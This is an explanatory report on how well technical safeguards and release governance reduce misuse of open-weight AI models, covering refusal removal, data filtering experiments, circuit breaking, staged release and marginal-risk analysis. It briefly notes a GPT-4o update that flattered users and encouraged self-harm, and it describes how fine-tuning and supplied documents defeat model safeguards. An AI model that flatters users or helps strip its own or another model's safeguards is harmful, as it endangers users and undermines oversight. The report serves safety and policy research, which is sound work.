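# Technical safeguards and governance for open-weight AI models: how much does each reduce harm?

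## What changes when a model's weights are public?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Meta's Llama. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Most of the familiar safeguards against misuse depend on that control. Once the weights are public, developers and governments have fewer ways to reduce harm, and how well each works varies greatly between threats such as sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

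"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders get the finished model but usually can't see what went into it.

### Weights, training and refusals

The list of weights is very long. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has nearly three trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, runs them through a fixed series of calculations with the weights, and predicts what text should come next. The weights come as ordinary files, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

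Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The model learns grammar, history and programming this way, along with anything dangerous in the text. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

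Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and outsiders use it to adapt a model to, for example, medical notes or a minority language. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with answers that decline them. It changes how the model responds to a request for a nerve agent recipe but leaves mostly intact any chemistry the model learned in pretraining.

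Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public. Removing them is a form of tampering, which means any change to a model's weights or internal workings that removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can strip refusals from an open-weight model "quickly and cheaply". Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models already exist whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards. A user can therefore download one of these models without knowing how to remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues also write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can at most make this onerous.

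Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users get harmful answers from them with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have broken safeguards using the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But in both cases the developer still runs the model, so it can monitor for misuse and intervene.

### What the developer gives up

A company that serves a closed model can put filters around it, which are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Some open-weight developers publish filters too, but users can choose not to run them. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in these filters for guarding against accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users, and for companies that want to build a safe product with the model.

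A developer that keeps its weights private can also find out who its customers are, offer riskier abilities only to people it has vetted, and ban accounts. Once weights are public, the developer can at most ask for a name before the first download, since later copies may come from other sources.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor use, because a model running on somebody's own machine sends them no record of what that person asked. Without those records, developers miss chances to catch abusers, and researchers struggle to learn how far a model has spread and what people do with it. The thin evidence on real-world misuse makes it hard to say how much harm any measure prevents, technical or not.

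Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which was being downloaded over three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI had no equivalent way to roll back that model, because a developer can publish a fix for an open-weight model but can't make anyone install it.

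Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that removing a model from a hosting site is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Their *International AI Safety Report* drew on more than 100 experts. Motivated people find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

A company that runs an open model for others regains some of the lost controls. This arrangement is common for the largest models because few people own the hardware to run them. On the capability index that Mozilla used in September, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. The best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by three points. Anyone who wants the strongest open model but has no cluster of servers must rent access from a company that can filter requests and check identities,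 though it may not do so.

### From developer to user

A model passes through several stages between its developers and its users, and someone can intervene at most of them.

| Stage | Who acts there | What they can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Amazon | Choose the training data, test for dangerous abilities, decide whether and when to publish, write the licence |
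| Distribution platform | Sites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face or CivitAI | Set terms of service, take down models that people have modified for harm |
| Modifier | Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or combines models and shares the result | Keep the safeguards or strip them, document the changes |
| Application or hosting service | Companies that run the model for customers | Filter, check identities, keep logs, close accounts |
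| User | The person at the keyboard | Misuse the model or not; defenders outside the chain can still block the harm itself |

In practice, models often take a more complicated path than the table shows, with many rounds of modification in several countries. Any participant can introduce a harmful behaviour that the next one inherits, which makes it unclear who should be held responsible for the harm. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey. American-branded products built on these models therefore inherit the effects of what Chinese developers removed from their training data or left in it.

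In the same survey, 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face, roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. A platform could therefore cover nearly all downloads by monitoring only those repositories. This would help less with rare, severe harms, because a single download by the wrong person could be enough to cause one.

Licences give developers a little influence over how others use their models after release. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The clause is there to make money, but a similar one could presumably require hosts to add filters or check their customers. It would not stop someone who runs the model at home and ignores the licence.

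### Three groups of measures

The measures that remain fall into three groups, according to where they act.

- **Safeguards in the weights** are part of the model and travel with every copy. Refusal training is one. Stronger versions aim at capability removal, which means making the model lack a dangerous ability, either by filtering the training data or by trying to erase the knowledge later. Others try to make the weights resist tampering.
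- **Release governance** covers the rules, commitments and reviews that decide whether and how a developer publishes weights.
- **Ecosystem-level practice** is what everyone else does: hosting platforms, cloud and payment firms, and those who defend against the harm directly, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Experts disagree about which measures count as technical and which as governance. The UK AI Security Institute lists staged release (opening access step by step before publishing the weights) and full-access audits as "procedural" strategies, while Casper and colleagues count staged deployment and tests of tampering among the technical problems. Both classifications are reasonable. Whether to hold an audit is a governance decision, but a serious audit has to include a technical attack, because an auditor who only prompts an open-weight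 model learns little about what it will do after someone has modified it. The auditor gets the weights, fine-tunes the model to bring out its most harmful abilities, and measures those. If the auditor is worse at this than real attackers, the audit will pass models it should have failed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, shows both kinds of measure in one release. Moonshot opened it to users of its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot had every control that a closed developer has, and could in principle have learned something that changed its plans. It had little room to change them, though, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had promised on the first day that the weights would be out by 4 November. Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that on the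 company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro without these cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts reversed only a small part of the gain from three months of progress.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable open-weight model as of early December 2026. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, the most capable American one, on 1 December. Close rivals include GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and the American startup Thinking Machines also have recent open-weight models. Chinese developers make most of the popular open-weight models.

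In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In September, Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about four months, and Hugging Face's autumn survey puts it at two to five months. Casper and colleagues cite an older estimate, from 2025, of 6 to 12 months.

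The gap between open and closed models varies a lot by task. In Amazon's comparison, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one software engineering benchmark, 77.9 to 75.2, but scores 35.7 against 70.2 on scientific computing tasks. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, the best open model scores 20.5 against 72.6. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in cyberattack skills (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). All these figures compare models that the public can use. Labs may have stronger private models, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than these figures suggest.

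Open-weight models are very widely used. Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Download counts are weak evidence of how much frontier models are used, though, because models with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion make up only 1%.

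People have good reasons to want open-weight models, which are often much cheaper than closed ones. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Fable 5, at $3.99 per task instead of $13.41, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a news report on the autumn survey. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its data there. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Researchers also rely on open weights. At the latest editions of the three main machine learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Some of that work is safety research that outsiders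 could not do without the weights, so a rule that keeps weights private would hinder safety research as well as raise costs.

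## How can technical safeguards and governance be compared?

Comparing ways to reduce harm first requires knowing how much harm open-weight models add, meaning harm that would not have happened without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it. For example, someone who uses a model to write a scam email might have written it anyway, and a spam filter might have caught it either way.

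### Marginal risk

The steps come from threat modelling, a routine in computer security for working out who might attack a system and how.

1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Spear phishing, which means scam emails tailored to one recipient, is older than any of them.
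3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws against distributing child abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add on top of that. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. An image generator that people can fine-tune to produce sexual pictures of a particular person adds a lot.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, since they can improve old defences and build new ones, sometimes with the same models.
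6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models make society less safe. Because they cover different steps, people who rely on them also tend to disagree without addressing the same questions.

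The team then assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could run the same models on their own systems, to which they have better access. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Faking such a picture in Photoshop takes skill, but a fine-tuned image generator takes almost none and can run on a laptop, where no one else can control its use.

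The software result is from February 2024 and is now outdated. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used an open model this way, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could chain flaws into multi-step attacks on its own, according to *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models. Researchers need to redo estimates of marginal risk as models improve.

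The comparison also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including a closed release of the same model, though they warn against treating a closed release as perfectly safe. Using the open models already available as the baseline is more awkward, because each new release may add little risk even if ten releases in a row add a great deal. The framework also has no step for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and it covers only threats that someone has already identified.

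### The value of the next improvement

Marginal risk is the harm that one more model adds. Measures against that harm can be assessed in a similar way, by what more spending on them would add. Even if data filtering is the best safeguard found so far, further work on safeguards could still be a poor use of the next million dollars, because the value of a whole approach is weak evidence of the value of improving it.

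A simple formula makes the difference easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

R = c × e × (1 − s)

R is the share of all misuse attempts that a safeguard prevents. Coverage, c, is the share of attempts that would start from a safeguarded model. Efficacy, e, is the share of those that the safeguard stops. Displacement, s, is the share of stopped attempts that succeed anyway because the person moves to an unprotected model.

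For example, if c = 0.3, e = 0.8 and s = 0.5, then 30 of every 100 attempts start with a safeguarded model, and the safeguard stops 24 of them. Half of those 24 people switch to another model and succeed, so the safeguard keeps 12 attempts from succeeding.

| Change | c | e | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Better safeguard | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 14.25% |
| Double the coverage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
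| Half the displacement | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Full coverage, no displacement | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| Full coverage, no displacement, better safeguard | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |

Compared with no safeguard, the original one prevents 12 attempts in 100. The better safeguard fails 5% of the time instead of 20%, yet it prevents only 2.25 more. Even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 15, because 70 of every 100 people never use a safeguarded model and half of those it stops go elsewhere. If everyone used a safeguarded model and nobody went elsewhere, the same technical improvement would prevent 15 more attempts in 100 instead of 2.25.

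Better safeguards reduce harm most when many developers adopt them, so technical work and governance can be complements. A rule that gets every developer to filter training data makes research on better filters more valuable. But requiring a safeguard everywhere achieves nothing if the safeguard stops nobody.

The formula doesn't account for how hard each change would be to make. Doubling coverage looks far better than improving the safeguard, but it might require persuading a competitor in another country to adopt the safeguard, which could be much harder than the research needed to improve it. The formula also treats coverage and displacement as independent, when they are probably linked, because people blocked by a safeguard have fewer models without one to switch to as coverage grows. If doubling coverage also halved displacement, R would reach 36%.

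Because coverage is measured by attempts, a safeguard on one popular model can matter more than safeguards on twenty obscure ones. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of open-weight video generators account for most of the sexual AI video in the online communities they studied. A decision about safeguards by one or two companies could therefore change coverage for that harm substantially.

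### When one unprotected model is enough

Averages are a bad guide to determined attackers. Someone prepared to spend months on an attack can compare the available models and pick the cheapest one that does the job. For that person, the relevant cost is:

attacker's cost = the lowest value, across all capable models, of (cost of running the model + circumvention cost)

Circumvention cost is what it takes to restore a removed ability enough for it to be useful for harm. If one capable model is cheap to run and has no safeguards, its circumvention cost is zero, and raising it for every other model changes nothing. In the earlier formula, displacement is then 1 and R is zero, however good the safeguard. But if the unprotected models are too weak for the task, a safeguard on a stronger model still delays the attacker until an unprotected one catches up.

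Open-weight rivals can quickly catch up with closed models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give the example of Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic flagged as potentially risky for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues note that these benchmarks don't correspond to the tests behind Anthropic's judgement, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.

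The R Street Institute makes the same point about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first made available only to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software with older open models. The institute concludes that restricting one model does not contain its capabilities. This is decent evidence about skilled professionals, though they were searching code in which Mythos had already found serious flaws, which is easier than searching without that knowledge. It is of little use for judging what an amateur could do.

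Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, made by some people, that safeguards are pointless once a single unprotected model is in circulation. They argue that friction reduces harm even when it doesn't stop anyone determined to cause it. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up if the easy tools block their requests and the alternatives take effort. Safeguards also prevent accidental harm, keep abusive uses from becoming normal, and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately bypassed them.

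They add that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained many image generators on the original, and people still use them.

### What online piracy can and can't show

Kamachee and colleagues cite online piracy as evidence that friction works. They report that removing piracy links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though pirated films are easy enough to find for anyone who tries.

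That range is hard to trace. The source cited for it is a Hudson Institute policy memo by Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, which gives the figure as "more than 14 percent", for e-books only. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) is the origin of that figure and examines how a book's sales changed once a private company started protecting it. The company had links to illegal copies removed, but it also had the copies themselves taken down, which nobody can do for every copy of a model's weights. The gain in sales therefore did not come only from making illegal copies harder to find.

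A closer match is a study of website blocking in Britain, where the pirated files stayed online and the blocks changed only how people could reach them. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three rounds of court-ordered blocks by internet providers. The 2012 round covered one site, The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular. The next two covered 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each round.

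Blocking The Pirate Bay alone produced no lasting rise in legal viewing. Its users went to other pirate sites or got round the block. After the two larger rounds of blocking, people who had used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming services by about 8% in 2013 and 7 to 12% in 2014. According to the study, this was most likely because people now had to find a new site, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it. The effect was modest in absolute terms, at roughly one extra legal viewing per person every four to six months in 2014.

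In the formula's terms, the 2012 block had low coverage and very high displacement, and displacement fell once the blocks were broad. This supports Kamachee and colleagues' general argument about friction, but it fits poorly with their claim that one company's safeguards remain valuable when other companies have none. One safeguarded model among many unprotected ones looks a lot like the block on The Pirate Bay. The evidence has other weaknesses. The study followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, earlier research on such measures is divided, and the research centre behind the study receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, although the association has no say over the work.

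The comparison with piracy applies much less well to determined attackers. Reimers found that most of the gain in e-book sales came from stopping casual infringement, and little from stopping professional piracy. Pirates who give up also have a cheap legal alternative, but someone planning an attack does not. If a tenth of pirates stop, publishers recover something like a tenth of their losses, whereas the danger of bioterrorism hardly changes if only the least competent tenth of would-be attackers stop.

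People can also download models that others have already stripped of safeguards. Safeguards that take a lot of money and skill to remove therefore protect best when nobody able to remove them wants to publish the resulting model.

Friction may still hinder some serious attackers. A small group with a strong motive but little technical ability might fail at an extra step, or make a mistake there that gets it caught. This seems plausible to me, but piracy research includes no estimate of how often it would happen.

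### Where people would put the next effort

The UK AI Security Institute names training data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important techniques. Curation, which includes data filtering, raises efficacy. An audit doesn't raise efficacy by itself, but a developer needs one to know whether its safeguard stops 80% of attempts or 30%. The institute describes its ratings as the best guesses of its own safeguards researchers. It is not a neutral judge, because it took part in one of the main studies of data filtering. It expects no technique to provide hard guarantees and thinks the techniques work best together.

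Casper and colleagues also want a mix of technical safeguards and governance. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, spread across training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of tampering, staged release and ways of tracing models after release. They treat the effectiveness of much of this work as uncertain. They leave non-technical measures out of scope without denying that these are crucial, so their list is not a reason to put technical work ahead of governance. Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson worked on both this paper and the one by Kapoor and colleagues, so the two groups are not rival camps.

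Sceptics of tamper resistance would move effort elsewhere. They argue that even the best current safeguards are cheap to undo and will get cheaper as computing prices fall, so better ones would mostly delay attackers while other defences are put in place. Their case is strongest for attackers with money and patience, and weaker for casual users, such as teenagers with only a phone.

Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which developers open a model further only as they demonstrate that it is safe. Most models could stay fully open. For the riskiest, credentialed researchers might download the weights through a vetting scheme like those that protect medical data, or work with the model in a closed environment without holding the weights. Some future models might not qualify for any open tier. Withholding a model's weights prevents almost all misuse of them unless they leak, but it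 doesn't prevent misuse of weights that a competitor releases. Tiered release therefore depends on common standards, which Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop together.

The R Street Institute argues that restricting American models pushes users towards Chinese ones, and would rather see investment in tools for validating models, voluntary federal guidelines and more research. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) argues that some interventions work better at choke points further down the path to harm, and that licensing and liability rules could hurt open developers disproportionately. A Stanford HAI summary of the marginal risk framework also lists protecting the targets of an attack as an option.

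Defences of this kind don't depend on which model the attacker used. A spam filter can catch a scam email whether a person, a safeguarded model or an unprotected one wrote it. Suppose such a defence blocks 30% of the attempts that get past the safeguards. In the starting example, 88 of 100 attempts get through, so the defence blocks about 26, more than twice as many as the safeguard prevented. It also shrinks the better safeguard's gain from 2.25 points to about 1.6, because some of the extra attempts that safeguard stops would have failed anyway. Wide adoption, by contrast, increases that gain.

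Like the other numbers, the 30% is invented, and the real figure must differ greatly between threats. For example, email providers can filter phishing for millions of people at once, but sexual deepfakes often spread through anonymous or encrypted channels where no company can see them. This is why Kapoor and colleagues thought deepfakes would be hard to defend against.

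## How much does removing dangerous knowledge from a model achieve?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls curating the training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". How hard a safeguard is to remove doesn't determine how many attempts at misuse it stops. For data filtering, that number depends a lot on the subject removed and on what the attacker already has.

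A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker can strip its refusals using harmless examples. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which takes accurate material and someone who can tell that it is accurate. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, but the methods tried so far mostly suppress the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

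### How the filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering for open-weight models. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons, namely the background knowledge someone would need before attempting to make one. An existing benchmark, WMDP, came with 24,453 scientific papers labelled as containing such knowledge.

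The filter has two stages.

1. **Blocklist.** The team had a language model, Llama 3.3, extract key terms from those papers. The resulting list has about 6,000 terms that seldom appear elsewhere. A simple text search then looked for them in over 400 million documents. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** The rest went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the risky papers from ordinary biology and other text. It gave each document a probability of being risky, and the team discarded those above a threshold.

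The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The run needed so little computation because text search takes hardly any and the classifier only had to read what the search had flagged.

The models behind the main results used a cruder version. For most of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. This removed 8.42% of documents, many of them benign. For the last stretch of training, which uses higher-quality text, the team used two variants. The "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents. The "weak" filter used both the blocklist and the classifier and removed 4.96%. The team replaced those with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the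 model still saw a normal amount of science.

### What filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model was trained on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered data, with more text added to keep the length the same. Everything else was identical, so the filtering explains any difference in their scores. Few groups outside the big companies can afford experiments like this.

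The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with the WMDP biology test, which has about 1,200 questions with four options each. Guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any virology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on which answer it rates as most probable.

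On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored clearly worse than the unfiltered model, though the best safeguards added after training lowered scores further. Scores barely changed on common sense, reading comprehension, 53 non-biology school and university subjects, and ordinary high-school and college biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article on the same study, reports that the strong filter caused slight losses in general knowledge. It describes the limited damage from discarding nearly a tenth of the training data as surprising, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

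For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method fine-tunes a finished model so that text on a dangerous subject disrupts its internal processing. In a second variant, the team also disturbed the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted answers, then trained the model against giving them. Earlier benchmarking had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method of its kind.

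The team then fine-tuned each model on the labelled papers as the main attack, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This took 17 hours on two graphics chips. A milder attack used Wikipedia text instead of the papers. The team also tested the models with the answer included in the prompt.

| Attack | Filtered models | Circuit-broken models |
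|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No gain in hazardous knowledge | Safeguard soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on the biology papers | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Scores soon returned to the unfiltered level |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Close to the unfiltered model | Largely failed to use the answer |
| Fine-tuning and answer supplied together | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

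Given the Wikipedia result, a company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents may accidentally remove the safeguard, and a filtered model doesn't have this problem.

Filtering withstood the main attack more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. This is a real advance, but the earlier methods were weak, and fine-tuning had undone them within a few hundred steps at most. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training material. EleutherAI therefore claims "resistance" rather than "robustness", and hopes this is enough against people who have little data.

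The experiment probably made both the filter and the attack look more effective than they would be in practice. The blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the exam questions, so the filter fitted the exam unusually well. A filter aimed at real weapons knowledge wouldn't have such a clearly defined target. The attack used that collection too, and a real attacker would rarely find the ideal study material already gathered and labelled.

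The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This didn't help much and was no better than simply leaving the papers out. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, and the team suspects that text sounding like biology was enough to help the models guess.

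### Supplying the missing knowledge

To test whether filtered models could use missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it, the team had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial for one who had read the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to read and use them.

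Circuit breaking does better here because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, regardless of where the facts came from. Combining it with filtering therefore covers more kinds of attack than either method alone. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then supplies the documents still gets past the combination.

In 2025 the team thought the retrieval problem was limited, arguing in a footnote that anyone who could find the papers could read them without the model's help. Their lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has since changed his mind. In an autumn 2026 post, he writes that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of the time (O'Brien, 2026). He points out that he can code well himself, yet having many AI agents run his experiments around the clock still helps him enormously. By the same reasoning, a model could greatly help someone who has the right papers but lacks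 the time or skill to use them.

He now worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture", and that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution when it isn't one. He would prefer a model that can neither learn the removed subject nor reason about it when someone supplies the material, and he thinks building one requires new science more than money.

But his first argument still holds for some people. An amateur who can't tell which papers matter gets less from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one, unless the model can search well enough to choose for them. This protection shrinks as search tools improve. Filtering's efficacy, e in the earlier formula, therefore depends on the user. On the results above, e would be high for someone who just asks questions and close to zero for someone who fine-tunes the model and gives it the literature.

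### Why other companies found less

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. It reports no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge, and noisier results in mathematics.

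A stricter filtering threshold would have removed more, but Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering first reduces a model's ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology. The headline figure comes from a threshold that avoided any significant loss. They did not test fine-tuning, so the study provides no evidence on tampering.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model's documentation, where OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. But according to Casper and colleagues, a study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found this filtering ineffective.

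One explanation is that OpenAI's filter was too weak or too narrow. According to the quotation in Fortune, the company reused an existing filter, whereas O'Brien's team built theirs for the purpose and accepted discarding a lot of harmless text. Small choices in filter design can also matter. In Anthropic's study, the classifier that did best on test documents was a large model following written instructions. When the researchers added it as a second check on their chosen filter, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI had written, looked too little like real web pages.

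Filtering may also work less well on larger models. A frontier model is trained on far more text than a 6.9-billion-parameter research model and learns more from each example, so it may learn more from the documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. If they do, the good results from small models won't apply to larger ones.

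The first explanation is simpler and probably accounts for much of the gap, but outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. Casper and colleagues say this makes precise comparison difficult.

Moonshot cut cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has around three trillion parameters and is much larger than the models in the biology studies. The cuts covered both the training text and the practice tasks from which the model learned by trial and error, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even so, the model lost under ten points on the exploitation test, a small effect compared with the near-chance scores in biology. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

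Moonshot's result may have more to do with hacking than with size, because the company deliberately kept general coding skills, and reading code closely is part of finding flaws in it. The test also measured whether the model could carry out a task, whereas WMDP measures whether it can recall a fact. Neither score shows how K3.1 Pro would perform after someone fine-tuned it on exploits.

### Finer filters and removable parts

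Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Models can learn a lot from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. Their models were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

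Researchers tested two ways to keep a model from learning medical knowledge. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal from them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model never sees them. Replacing the tokens removed more medical knowledge. The hard part is deciding which tokens count as medical, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the sentence. A small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word identified medical tokens better than a larger general-purpose one.

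After token removal, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Models trained with document filtering did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and produced answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their performance fell slightly in biology but not measurably in other subjects.

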